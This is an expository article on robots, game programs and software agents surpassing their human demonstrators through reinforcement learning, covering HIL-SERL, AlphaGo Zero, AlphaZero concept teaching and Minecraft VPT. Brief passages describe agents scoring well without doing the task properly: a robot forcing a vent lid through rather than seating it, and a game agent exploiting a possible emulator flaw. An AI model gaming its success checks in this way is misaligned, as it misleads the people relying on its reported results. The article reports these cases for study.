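Suppose a robot is folding a shirt and the value function predicts that it needs 100 more steps. Fifty steps later, the value function predicts only 30 more. The advantage is −50 − 30 + 100 = 20, because the robot has made 70 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps. If the robot fumbles and the second prediction is 70 steps instead, the advantage is −20.

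The full procedure is:

1. Train the model on human demonstrations of the chosen task.
2. Let the robot attempt the task, with people recording whether each attempt succeeded and sometimes taking over to correct it.
3. Train the value function on all the data so far.
4. Attach the text "Advantage: positive" to actions whose advantage is above a threshold and "Advantage: negative" to the others. The person's corrections always count as positive.
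5. Train the policy to predict the recorded actions, with this label as an extra input.
6. When the robot works by itself, always give the policy the positive label. Repeat from step 2 if necessary.

The policy still learns by predicting recorded actions, as in behaviour cloning, but the label separates the good examples from the bad. By Bayes' rule,

P(action | positive) = P(action) × P(positive | action) / P(positive)

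At the road junction, an ordinary clone takes the quicker left turn 70% of the time. Suppose 80% of left turns and 20% of right turns earn the positive label. With the positive label as input, the policy turns left with probability 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.06), or about 90%.

The formula also shows why this method is better suited to refining actions than inventing them. An action that never occurs in the data has zero probability whatever the label. If the recordings contained only lifts, asking for better actions would produce only better lifts. New actions can enter the data through randomness in the robot's attempts or through human corrections, and later rounds can then reinforce them. Amin and colleagues describe this exploration as largely greedy and say it leaves plenty of room for improvement.

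In tests, the model used two arms to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble cardboard boxes. The main measure was throughput, the number of successes per hour. The robot's own practice more than doubled the model's throughput on espresso and a varied set of laundry, and cut failures by about half. The final success rate was above 90% on every task except the varied laundry. In longer runs, the robot made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours.

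Throughput depends on both speed and reliability, but most of the gain on the espresso task must have come from speed. If the failure rate fell from 20% to 10%, the success rate would rise only from 80% to 90%. That would increase throughput by about an eighth, or somewhat more if failed attempts take longer than successful ones.

One experiment isolated the effect of practice by having the robot fold T-shirts and shorts for two rounds without human corrections. Its throughput still rose by 50%. The first round brought the success rate above 90%, and the second mainly made the robot faster. Amin and colleagues note that corrections alone are unlikely to improve overall speed, which fits the HG-DAgger results.

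In another test, the robot had to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which it had often got this wrong. After two rounds of practice without corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time. The robot carried out familiar methods faster and with fewer mistakes, but these results do not include a new way to fold a shirt or make coffee.

### Small corrections to a copied policy

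HIL-SERL has since run into difficulty with longer tasks. Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026), in *Res-HIL*, tested it on routing a cable around an obstacle and plugging in the end. It never succeeded. Their own system, Res-HIL, starts with a policy cloned from 20 human demonstrations and leaves that policy unchanged. A second network learns a correction to each action:

action sent to the robot = cloned action + correction

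The corrections start at zero, so the robot begins with the cloned policy's skill. When a person takes over, the second network learns the difference between the person's action and the cloned policy's action. The three steps before the person took over probably led to the problem, so they also lose some reward, and the last step loses the most. A further penalty discourages large corrections.

The team tested each policy from 50 starting positions and repeated the training three times. The table gives the final success rates and the average time of successful attempts:

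| Task | Cloned, 20 demonstrations | Cloned, 100 demonstrations | HIL-SERL | Res-HIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg in hole, easy | 36%, 6.4 s | 84%, 2.9 s | 100%, 2.2 s | 100%, 2.7 s |
| Peg in hole, hard | 28%, 8.2 s | 60%, 5.7 s | 94%, 2.7 s | 96%, 3.4 s |
| Fit a vent lid | 44%, 6.8 s | 80%, 6.0 s | 84%, 2.0 s | 100%, 6.0 s |
| Cable, two cameras | 46%, 7.4 s | 80%, 6.6 s | 0% | 88%, 7.0 s |
| Cable, three cameras | 70%, 9.9 s | 92%, 8.0 s | 0% | 100%, 8.3 s |

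Training on the cable tasks lasted 45 minutes, while Luo and colleagues had trained HIL-SERL for six hours on the timing belt. HIL-SERL might have learned to route the cable with more time. But Res-HIL's cloned policy could already complete the whole sequence about half the time or more, so Res-HIL did not have to relearn it.

Building on the cloned policy also seems to have limited Res-HIL's speed. Res-HIL more than halved the cloned policy's times on the peg tasks but saved only 5% to 17% on the others. HIL-SERL was faster on all three tasks both systems learned. On the cable tasks, Res-HIL was slightly slower than the policy cloned from 100 demonstrations, so its main advantage there was reliability.

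The vent lid is the clearest case of a robot arm switching to a different method. The researchers required the robot to insert one edge of the lid and then the other, but HIL-SERL sometimes pushed the lid straight through the opening. The lid ended up in place, but the team counted these attempts as failures because pushing could damage the parts. Counting them as successes would have raised HIL-SERL's success rate from 84% to 100%.

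This is like sliding the box and scratching the table. A success detector that checked only the lid's final position would reward both methods equally, and discounting would favour the quicker one. Res-HIL's penalty on large corrections probably helped keep the robot to the required order. Such corrections can still lead to a new method, as when a robot learned to nudge a cube before grasping it.

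### Faster than a person at the controls

Comparisons with cloned policies do not show whether a robot is faster than its human operators. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence described RL Token, a system it compared more directly with human operators. RL Token attaches a small policy to a large vision-language-action model and trains only the small policy during practice. Within a few hours, it sped up the most delicate stage of each of four tasks by up to three times, and on some tasks it was faster than people operating the robot.

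One of those tasks was plugging in an Ethernet cable. According to the article *A Polish-founded robot that drives screws faster than humans*, half of the robot's insertions were faster than the best trial by a human operator. The operators again worked through the robot's controls, not by hand.

Other recent work improves large pretrained policies through practice. In *EXPO-FT*, Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) use a small policy to edit the large one's actions. Their robot learned to hang a string of lights and plug it in, hit a pool ball into a pocket and put a flower in a wine bottle. The scene may change while a large model calculates each action, and *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) extends the same system to account for this delay. Both projects aim mainly to improve reliability, not to find new ways of doing a task.

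### The dispute between Shao and Hsu

At a conference in Macau on 2 December 2026, two founders of Chinese robotics companies disagreed about how much robots learn from people (Gordon, 2026, *China’s robotics sector is split on how to best train machines*). Tianlan Shao, whose company Mech-Mind supplies vision systems and software for industrial robots, said, "It's a hoax that robots learn from human behavior," and claimed that 99% of the ability behind impressive robot performances does not come from copying people. Michael Hsu, whose company PaXini makes touch sensors for robots, called recorded human actions the "fastest way" to train a robot and reinforcement learning "a very slow way".

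Most companies that train humanoid robots currently side with Hsu in practice. Gordon reports that they rely mainly on teleoperation and use reinforcement learning mostly for walking and balance. China has also built state-backed centres where workers guide humanoids through tasks in mock kitchens and care rooms.

The experiments contradict Shao's claim as a general statement. HIL-SERL never succeeded without human examples, and Res-HIL and Physical Intelligence's model both began as copies of human behaviour. None of these studies measured what share of a robot's ability came from people, and the 99% figure would be hard to interpret anyway. If success is 0% without human examples and 100% with both examples and practice, it can't be divided into a share for each.

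Shao's argument is stronger when it comes to the best way to do a task. HIL-SERL and HG-DAgger had similar human data, but only HIL-SERL, which learned from reward, became faster. Some robots also learn without demonstrations, such as the simulated ones that flipped a drawer into a cabinet.

In *Revisiting the "Push-T" Robot Manipulation Task with Agentic Robotics*, Xie, Chen and Goldberg (2026) asked a coding agent, Claude Code with the model Fable 5, to write a program for pushing a T-shaped block into position. The agent used no demonstrations and tested its ideas in a simulator. Its program succeeded every time and needed half as many steps as the best policy cloned from 200 human demonstrations. The step count does not show whether the program pushed the block in a new way or just wasted less movement. The agent's language model had learned from a great deal of human writing, though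 not from recordings of this task.

Hsu is right that reinforcement learning without human examples can be very slow on a real robot. But once a robot has some examples, practice can be quicker than recording more. Iavorskaia and colleagues took about an hour to record 100 demonstrations of the cable task, and the policy cloned from these demonstrations reached a 92% success rate with three cameras. Res-HIL reached the same rate after 20 demonstrations, which would take about 12 minutes to record at that pace, and 10 minutes of practice with a person making corrections. This comparison covers one task on one robot. Hsu's argument may be stronger for general-purpose robots, because practising thousands of tasks one by one would take a long time.

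Some researchers also expect developers to combine the two approaches on a large scale. Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, predicts that developers will first train robots by imitation on large datasets and then improve them by reinforcement learning in simulators. Shao supported the opposite view with the example of chess, where the best programs did not need human games. But a chess program can practise without breaking anything, and the rules determine who has won. A robot that pushes a lid through a vent may damage it, and someone has to decide whether that counts as success.

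## Chess and Go programs that outplayed the people they learned from

Chess and Go players have numerical ratings, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about three games in four. Programs have reached higher ratings than the people they learned from in two ways. Some only imitate people but leave out many of their mistakes. Others search ahead and practise against themselves, and these have found strong moves that people did not play.

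### Imitation without the mistakes

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks on human games from the chess website Lichess. Starting with about a billion games, they trained one network on games by players rated up to 1,000, another on games by players rated up to 1,300 and a third on games by players rated up to 1,500. Each network read the games as text and learned to predict the next character. This is a bare form of behaviour cloning, since the networks had no reward, rules or view of the board. A network that failed to write a legal move in five tries lost the game.

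The team tested the networks in games against Stockfish, a strong chess program with adjustable levels. When the networks almost always chose their most probable move, the two trained on the weaker groups both played at about 1,500. The one trained only on players rated up to 1,000 was nearer 1,450. It was much better than any of its demonstrators, since by the standard formula a player rated 450 points higher is expected to score more than 90% against the weaker player. It was still a modest player and tended to lose to Stockfish's lowest level.

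The improvement comes from a kind of majority vote. Suppose that in some position, players choose the best move 40% of the time and spread their errors over four other moves, at 15% each. A program that copied them perfectly would also choose the best move 40% of the time, but one that always played their most common move would be right every time. In a game with five such positions, a player would get all five right about once in 100 games, instead of every game like the second program.

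A setting called *temperature*, written τ, controls how strongly a program favours its most probable move. In the usual version, the program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1:

P_τ(move) = P(move)^(1/τ) / Σ P(each move)^(1/τ)

At a temperature of 1, the best move in the example keeps its probability of 40%. At 0.5 its probability rises to 64%, and at 0.25 it rises to 93%. Zhang and colleagues used 0.001, which almost always selects the most probable move.

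They also prove that lowering the temperature is necessary in their setting. If all the players face the same kinds of position, a perfect clone gets their average score, which cannot be higher than the best player's.

A vote can also combine players' different strengths. Suppose every position offers five moves, and one player always finds the best move in openings but guesses at random in endgames, while another does the reverse. If openings and endgames are equally common, each player is right 60% of the time. Averaging their move probabilities gives the best move 60% and each other move 10% in both kinds of position, so the vote always picks the best move.

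### Why stronger players made worse teachers

Playing the most common human move helps a program only if people make different mistakes. If 35% of players find the best move and 45% fall into the same trap, the program falls into the trap every time and does worse than the players it learned from.

The network trained on games by players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these players' moves were not varied enough. To test this, they measured how much players' moves varied in positions that occurred more than 100 times in the games. Moves varied most in the games of players rated up to 1,000 and least in the games of players rated up to 1,500. The researchers suggest that a 1,000-rated player resembles a 1,500-rated player who makes random slips, but that 1,500-rated players do not differ from 2,000-rated players in this way. If so, the 1,500-rated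 players lacked knowledge, and a vote among them could not supply what most of them did not know.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The evidence comes from three networks and covers only common positions, mostly from openings and endgames. Other things also change as players improve.

The evidence that the vote removes blunders is stronger. The researchers took 100 games by the network trained on the weakest players and used Stockfish to compare its moves at low temperature with those it might have made at a temperature of 1. The low temperature raised the average estimated chance of winning from 37.8% to about 40%, mostly through large gains in a few positions. It also raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's top choice from 22.6% to 29.6%.

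### Can a vote find a new method?

Zhang and colleagues state that their results are not evidence that a model can produce solutions beyond a human expert's. The most common move in a familiar position must be one that people have played. In the fictional box example, all ten people would vote for lifting.

After about 15 moves, nearly every chess game is unique. The network then has to generalise from similar positions, and it may well choose a move that nobody has played in the current one. But its training rewards it only for predicting human moves, so it has no particular tendency to depart from human play where that would be better.

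Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, studied other ways in which an imitator can do better than its sources. Their demonstrators were simulated experts who wrote about invented people and places, so the researchers knew exactly what each expert knew. They tested three cases:

- **Different mistakes.** Each expert knew as little as 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. A language model trained on 100 experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer.
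- **Different specialities.** Each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. With enough experts, the model came close to a perfect score, provided that they wrote mostly about what they knew. This can work even if the non-experts share a misconception, because they seldom write about that subject.
- **Facts to combine.** One expert might know where a person was born and another who governs that town, while neither could name the governor of the person's birthplace. The model answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. Its score rose above 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step.

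The last case involves more than a vote, since the model gave correct answers that none of its sources could have given. A chess program might similarly combine one player's opening with another's endgame and play a game that neither could have played, but the parts would all have come from people. Abreu and colleagues say their framework does not cover "skill discovery", which finding a new method would require. Their experts were also simple programs that stated facts, so the results are only a rough guide to how a model combines the skills of real players.

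Other work on imitating chess players aims to reproduce their mistakes as well as their good moves. *Chessformer* (2026) presents Maia-3, a model that predicts the move a person of a given rating will make. Its intended uses are human-like opponents and teaching tools. The standard score for such models is the percentage of positions in which they predict the move the person played. A model that predicts a better move where the player blundered scores lower, even though it would win more games.

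### AlphaGo and move 37

AlphaGo, a Go program from the company DeepMind, began with imitation but did not stop there. Its developers built it in stages:

1. They trained a *policy network* to predict the moves of strong human players.
2. They improved this network by reinforcement learning, letting it play against itself with winning as the reward.
3. They trained a *value network* on games of self-play to predict, from any position, who would win.
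4. They combined the networks with *tree search*, in which the program tries out many possible continuations before each move and spends most of its effort on the promising ones.

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, four games to one. Its most famous move was the 37th of the second game, a stone placed diagonally next to one of Lee's. According to a book chapter published by Manning, the move stunned many professionals, and Lee studied the board for 12 minutes before replying.

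*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* explains that AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human player would make this move. This often-cited figure did not measure how good the move was or how likely AlphaGo was to play it.

AlphaGo could play a move that it expected almost no person to play because its search used the human-based probabilities only as a starting point. At each step, the search follows the move with the highest value of

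Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average result the program has estimated for the move so far, P is the probability the policy network gives it, and n is the number of times the search has tried it. N is the total number of times the search has tried any move from that position, and c is a constant. The second part of the formula is a bonus for moves to which the policy network gives a high probability and which the search has rarely tried. This formula is from AlphaGo's successor, and AlphaGo's was almost the same.

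If all the moves look equally good, the search tries them roughly in proportion to P, so it first tries a move with a probability of 1 in 10,000 after about 10,000 trials. If the result is clearly better than for the other moves, the search keeps returning to that move, because by then the bonuses are small and the choice depends mainly on Q. But if another move already looks much better, the search may never try the unusual one. Similarly, the blog post *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* reports finding nothing in the published description of AlphaGo to suggest that the program evaluates every legal move at least once, so it might have missed move 37.

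AlphaGo learned from human games where to look first, while its search and value network let it choose move 37, which was very improbable based on those games. AlphaGo won the game, but one win cannot show how much a single move contributed.

### Learning without human games

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned without the human games used to train earlier versions. It started with random moves and was given only the rules and a few facts about the board, such as its symmetry. Its single neural network produced a probability p for each move and a prediction v of the game's result.

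Before each move in a practice game, the program ran 1,600 trials of its search. The share of trials that went to each move gave a second set of probabilities, π. These usually favoured much stronger moves than the network's own probabilities did. After the game, training adjusted the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where z is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the sum runs over the possible moves. The full formula also has a penalty that discourages overfitting.

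The term −Σ π log p in AlphaGo Zero's training objective is the loss used in behaviour cloning, but the demonstrator is now the program's own search. The network learns to immediately choose the moves that the search needed 1,600 trials to find. The next search then starts from the improved network's probabilities and finds better moves. AlphaGo Zero's training examples therefore improve as it does, unlike the fixed set used to train a clone of human players.

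Such a loop could get stuck if the network gave a good move too low a probability early on, because a search of 1,600 trials misses most moves given a probability of 1 in 10,000. The developers therefore mixed random noise into the probabilities at the start of each search, with a weight of 25%. The search could then try any move and still reject it if it turned out badly.

After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero chased captures like a human beginner. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after three days and 4.9 million practice games it beat that version 100–0. During training it discovered several corner sequences common in professional play, and it later came to favor variations that were previously unknown. Human beginners learn early about "ladders", long chains of forced moves that end in a capture, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late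 in its training.

DeepMind (2017) attributed AlphaGo Zero's strength to being "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". The 100–0 result does not isolate this cause, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. In a separate test, two changes to the network's design each added about 600 rating points.

A fairer comparison is with AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning algorithm and type of network but started from human games. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it 89–11. AlphaGo Master also used some hand-designed features, so even this match does not isolate the effect of the human games. AlphaGo Master had beaten top professionals 60–0, so starting from human games did not prevent a program with search and self-play from going far beyond people.

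### Predicting people and beating them

Silver and colleagues also ran an experiment that separates fidelity from skill. They trained a second network, with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's, to predict the moves in games between people on an online Go server. They then tested both networks on professional games that neither had seen:

| Network | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting the winner |
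|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Trained by self-play for 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Larger network, trained by self-play for 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The network trained on human games was the best at predicting what professionals would do. Yet when each network played with the help of search, the self-play program was beating the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training. The self-play networks were also better at predicting who would win the professional games, since a lower error is better. (A sentence in the paper's main text gives the opposite ranking, but the published figures are clear.)

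The human-trained network learned from amateur games, so a network trained only on the best professionals might have played better. Still, the result shows that a program can match people's moves less closely and be much better at the task. Choosing between these two networks by how well they predicted professionals' moves would have meant picking the weaker player.

Strong play can still resemble professional play. In the table, a network that had never seen a human game chose the professional's move about half the time. The larger self-play network, which belonged to a stronger program, agreed with professionals more often than the smaller one did. Overall agreement is a poor guide to skill partly because a few moves can decide a game, and two programs that agree on nine moves out of ten may differ on a decisive one.

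AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what people knew about Go and then improved on parts of it. Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, was therefore exaggerating when he said, after losing to AlphaGo Master in 2017, that "computers tell us that humans are completely wrong" (quoted in *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*).

Much of the program's strength also came from search. The large network was rated 3,055 when it played its most probable move without searching, and 5,185 when it searched ahead. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* notes that no human player has exceeded 3,900. Search therefore took the program from below the best human players to far above them. A person who wants to learn from such a program has to find ideas that work without thousands of trials per move.

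### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could still detect many human chess concepts in its network's internal activity.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not already have. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers for each position. Their search had four steps:

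1. They picked positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. These positions probably involve something that AlphaZero learned late.
2. In each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines that it considered and rejected. They looked for a direction v, with as few non-zero numbers as possible, such that v · z was at least as high at every step of the chosen line as in the rejected ones. Here z is the network's activity. They reversed the comparison for plans that work by avoiding something.
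3. They checked whether the concept was teachable. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. It trained on some of these positions and took a test on others. This step eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.
4. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human games. This eliminated 27.1% of the rest.

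Fewer than 20 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters. The last step makes it likely that a concept is unusual in human play, but it doesn't rule out that some player has had the idea.

Four of the world's top grandmasters then tried to learn some of these concepts. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept. They next studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally solved new ones. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move:

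| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters went from 25% correct to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

One puzzle gives an example of a new idea. AlphaZero, playing White, moves a bishop to g5, where a black pawn can attack it by advancing to h6, and then retreats the bishop to e3. The grandmaster moved the bishop straight to e3, the natural developing move. Though AlphaZero's detour looks pointless, it lures the pawn forward and weakens the black king's defences. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. If the pawn were not on h6, White would lose in the same line.

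Chess players have long known about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing the queen, but AlphaZero combined the two in a new way, in positions where doing so goes against human principles. Schut and colleagues suggest that people learn rules of thumb, such as protecting the king and not trading valuable pieces for less valuable ones, and that these rules narrow what they consider. AlphaZero learned without such rules and gives less weight to material than people do.

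Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. It had only four participants, and the later puzzles may have been easier by chance. It also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied other difficult puzzles. After seeing AlphaZero's solutions, the participants may simply have started to look for stranger moves. The researchers think this less likely with players who routinely look for hidden ideas, but they do not rule it out.

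A longer preprint of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), describes one grandmaster who did not pick up a concept that involved gaining space on the board while having fewer pieces. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed it in one afterwards. In the final puzzles, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one. The researchers suspect that the players chose familiar strategies even when they had learned the concept.

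The grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's demonstrations, seeing its moves and calculations without a statement of the idea behind them. The researchers warn that their own descriptions of the concepts may also be incomplete. A person can therefore learn to find a program's move without being able to state the rule behind it.

### How Go players changed after AlphaGo

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves made by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They scored each move with KataGo, a Go program stronger than any person, by comparing the chance of winning after that move with the chance after the move KataGo rated best. The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other strong programs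 in 2017.

Play also became more novel. For each game, the researchers found the first move, within the first 60, that made the sequence different from every earlier game in their records. After 2016 this move began to come earlier, even though it should come later as the records grow, because more sequences have already been played.

Before the strong programs arrived, new moves averaged 0.61 points lower than familiar ones on the study's quality index. Afterward, familiar moves improved by 0.60 points and new moves by about 1.11, which shrank the gap to about 0.09 points. Professionals were therefore trying new moves sooner and choosing better ones.

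Memorising the programs' moves may explain part of the professionals' improvement, but it cannot explain all of it. Shin and colleagues found that about 60% of the professionals' moves differed from KataGo's preferred move, and that the quality of these moves rose too. Quality also improved in moves 21 to 50, by which point 99% of games no longer follow any earlier sequence. It improved even in replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would no longer help.

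These measurements use KataGo to evaluate play, so a player who adopts its style will tend to score better. KataGo is a reasonable standard because it is so much stronger than the players, but it is not a perfect one. Superhuman Go programs have also had weaknesses that opponents could exploit, and Schut and colleagues cite evidence from 2022 that deliberately chosen changes to a position may mislead AlphaZero.

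A natural experiment described in the review *Computers and chess masters* is better evidence than the timing alone that the programs caused the improvement. Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while comparable players with access did. The review also reports that younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

Programs have since become a standard part of serious Go study, and people's moves have become more like theirs. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a comparison of players' moves in matches from the past 300 years with those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. Agreement had long been rising, but it rose steeply from 2017, when such a program became publicly available. Some of the novelty that Shin and colleagues measured is therefore new only compared with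 earlier human games, since the players had learned it, directly or indirectly, from programs.

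## Software agents trained on recordings and writings of people

AlphaZero learned from games with exact rules and a clear winner. Most work people do on computers has neither, but it leaves behind videos, logs of key presses and huge amounts of text. Software agents can begin by imitating this material and then improve through practice. Some have found useful methods that nobody showed them, and some have found ways to score well without doing the task.

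### One recording of *Montezuma's Revenge*

In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player explores rooms, collecting keys and diamonds and avoiding traps. To reach the first key, the player has to climb down a ladder, a rope and another ladder, jump over a skull and climb up a third ladder. An agent that presses buttons at random earns a reward only about once in half a million steps, so plain reinforcement learning has almost no rewards to learn from.

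Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, overcame this problem with one recording. They played the game themselves, using a tool that let them rewind and correct mistakes, and scored 71,500 in about 15 minutes of play. Their agent first practised from a point near the end of the recording. Once at least 20% of its attempts matched or beat the researchers' score for the rest of the game, the program moved the starting point slightly earlier, and it repeated this until the agent was playing from the beginning. DemoStart later used a similar approach with robot hands.

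If a reward requires 20 correct choices in a row, with two options each time, random play needs about 2²⁰ attempts, roughly a million. An agent that works backwards learns one choice at a time, and the work grows with the square of the number of choices, which is 400 here.

The agent's reward was the game score, so it gained nothing by copying the recording. It scored 74,500 in about 12 minutes. It mostly followed the researchers' route, but it picked up more diamonds and at one point took a different route, using a key that reappears after enough time. Salimans and Chen hadn't known that the key could reappear. They call this a feature of the game, but OpenAI, in the notes it published with the code, calls it a flaw in the emulator, the program that imitates the original game console. If it is a flaw, the trick might not work on a real console.

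OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018) credits the choice of reward for the agent finding methods the demonstrators did not use. However, the agent scored only about 4% more than the recording, and the demonstrators were novices. Expert players without a rewind tool have scored more than ten times as much.

The agent was also fragile. When the researchers made the game repeat the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, its average score fell to 10,000. Some training runs failed completely, and the method worked much worse on other difficult games, such as *Pitfall*. Later in 2018, *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Stanley and Clune) described a system that needed no human recording. It searched the game for good routes by itself, then used Salimans and Chen's method to train an agent on them.

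### Labelling 70,000 hours of Minecraft

There are huge numbers of online videos of people playing Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools. The videos do not record which keys the players pressed. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, filled in the missing actions as follows:

1. They paid people to play while software recorded their key presses and mouse movements.
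2. They used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train a network to work out which action a player took at each moment of a video.
3. The network labelled about 70,000 hours of online video.
4. The team cloned a policy from the labelled videos.

Labelling a video is easier than playing the game because the network can look at later frames as well as earlier ones. If a menu appears in the next frame, the player probably just pressed the key that opens it. The network identified 90.6% of key presses correctly in recordings it had not trained on. Further tests suggested that as little as 100 hours of recorded key presses would have been enough.

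The cloned policy could chop down trees, swim and hunt animals, but it made an average of only 0.19 crafting tables an hour, compared with the paid players' 5.44. Early versions also copied the players' pauses too often. The players pressed nothing 35% of the time, while the clones often did nothing for more than 95% of the time, like the robot arms that stalled before difficult movements. Removing idle frames from the data helped.

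Training the policy further to imitate videos of the game's opening minutes improved its existing skills, but the team saw no new behaviours. Training it to imitate the paid players as they built houses also taught it to make wooden and stone tools.

The team then used reinforcement learning to train the policy to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, a task that usually takes a skilled player more than 20. The agent earned a reward for each item it needed along the way. An agent that started from random actions never learned to collect logs reliably, which is normally the first step. An agent that started from the general clone got as far as making a furnace but never smelted iron in it. The best agent started from the clone with extra training on opening minutes. The table compares it with people who had the same goal and time limit:

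| Item | Agent | Human players |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | over 80% of games | 57% |
| Diamond | almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

The agent did better than people on the intermediate items and worse on the final goal. This comparison is fairer than most comparisons between people and robot arms, because the people and the agent both used the game's ordinary mouse and keyboard controls. But the agent had practised for about 1.3 million ten-minute games, or roughly 25 years of play.

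The agent learned to mine in efficient patterns and to burn wooden pickaxes as fuel when it moved on to iron tools. The researchers had expected players to burn coal and place torches for light, so they included both items in the reward, but the agent rarely did either. Baker and colleagues call burning the pickaxes an advanced technique but do not claim it was new to human players. It would be hard to show that nobody demonstrated it in the 70,000 hours of video.

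Developers have since cloned people's behaviour from recordings of many more games and programs. Nvidia's NitroGen, released in late 2025, learned from about 40,000 hours of video covering more than 1,000 games. The players in these videos displayed their controller's buttons on the screen. The OpenCUA project (2025) cloned people's use of ordinary applications and websites. Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4 (2025) learned a simulation of Minecraft from recordings and practised inside it. It then occasionally collected diamonds in the actual game, where it had never practised. Like the robot hands, an agent trained this way could learn methods that work only in the simulation.

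### What a KL penalty discourages

Baker and colleagues' agent could easily have lost skills that it had copied from people. Knowing how to use a furnace earns nothing while an agent is still learning to chop trees, so training can erase the skill before it becomes useful. To prevent this, they added a *KL penalty*, a cost for moving away from the cloned policy. Training minimised

L = L_RL + ρ × KL(π_clone, π)

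where

KL(π_clone, π) = Σ π_clone(a|s) log [π_clone(a|s) / π(a|s)]

L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, π is the policy being trained, and π_clone is the cloned policy, which stays fixed. The sum runs over the possible actions, and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. When the two policies are identical, the penalty is zero.

Without the penalty, progress stalled after about 100,000 games. The agent learned to obtain logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables but nothing later in the sequence, whereas the agent trained with the penalty reached diamonds. This difference is large, but the size of the penalty's effect is uncertain because the team also had to use a lower learning rate for the test without it, and each result came from a single training run.

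When ρ was too high, the agent couldn't pursue the reward properly, and when it was too low, the agent forgot its skills. The team therefore started with ρ at 0.2 and reduced it by 0.05% after each round of training. This kept the agent close to human play while it learned the basics and gave it more freedom to depart from that play later.

The order of the two policies in the formula affects what the penalty discourages. Baker and colleagues' formula weights each action by how often the clone takes it, so it mainly protects existing skills. Suppose a clone of the ten lifts in the fictional box example slides the box once in a million attempts, and reinforcement learning raises that to half of attempts. The penalty would be about 0.69. If the agent stopped lifting completely, the penalty would be infinite.

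Developers of language models usually reverse the order, so that the formula weights each action by how often the new policy takes it. Sliding the box half the time then costs about 6.2, and always sliding it costs about 13.8. This version mainly discourages actions that the original policy would almost never take. For a single choice, the policy that earns the most reward after the penalty is

π(a) = π_ref(a) × exp(reward(a) / β) / Z

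Here π_ref is the original, or *reference*, policy, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the box example, the reward is 5 for lifting and 7.5 for sliding. With β = 1, the best policy slides the box only about once in 80,000 attempts. With β = 0.1, it almost always slides. Sliding becomes more likely than lifting when β falls below about 0.18. A developer can therefore use β to control how much more reward a method must earn before the agent adopts it, and how unlikely the method can be under the original policy. If the original policy gives a method a probability of exactly zero, no finite reward will make the agent use it.

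### Reasoning without human worked solutions

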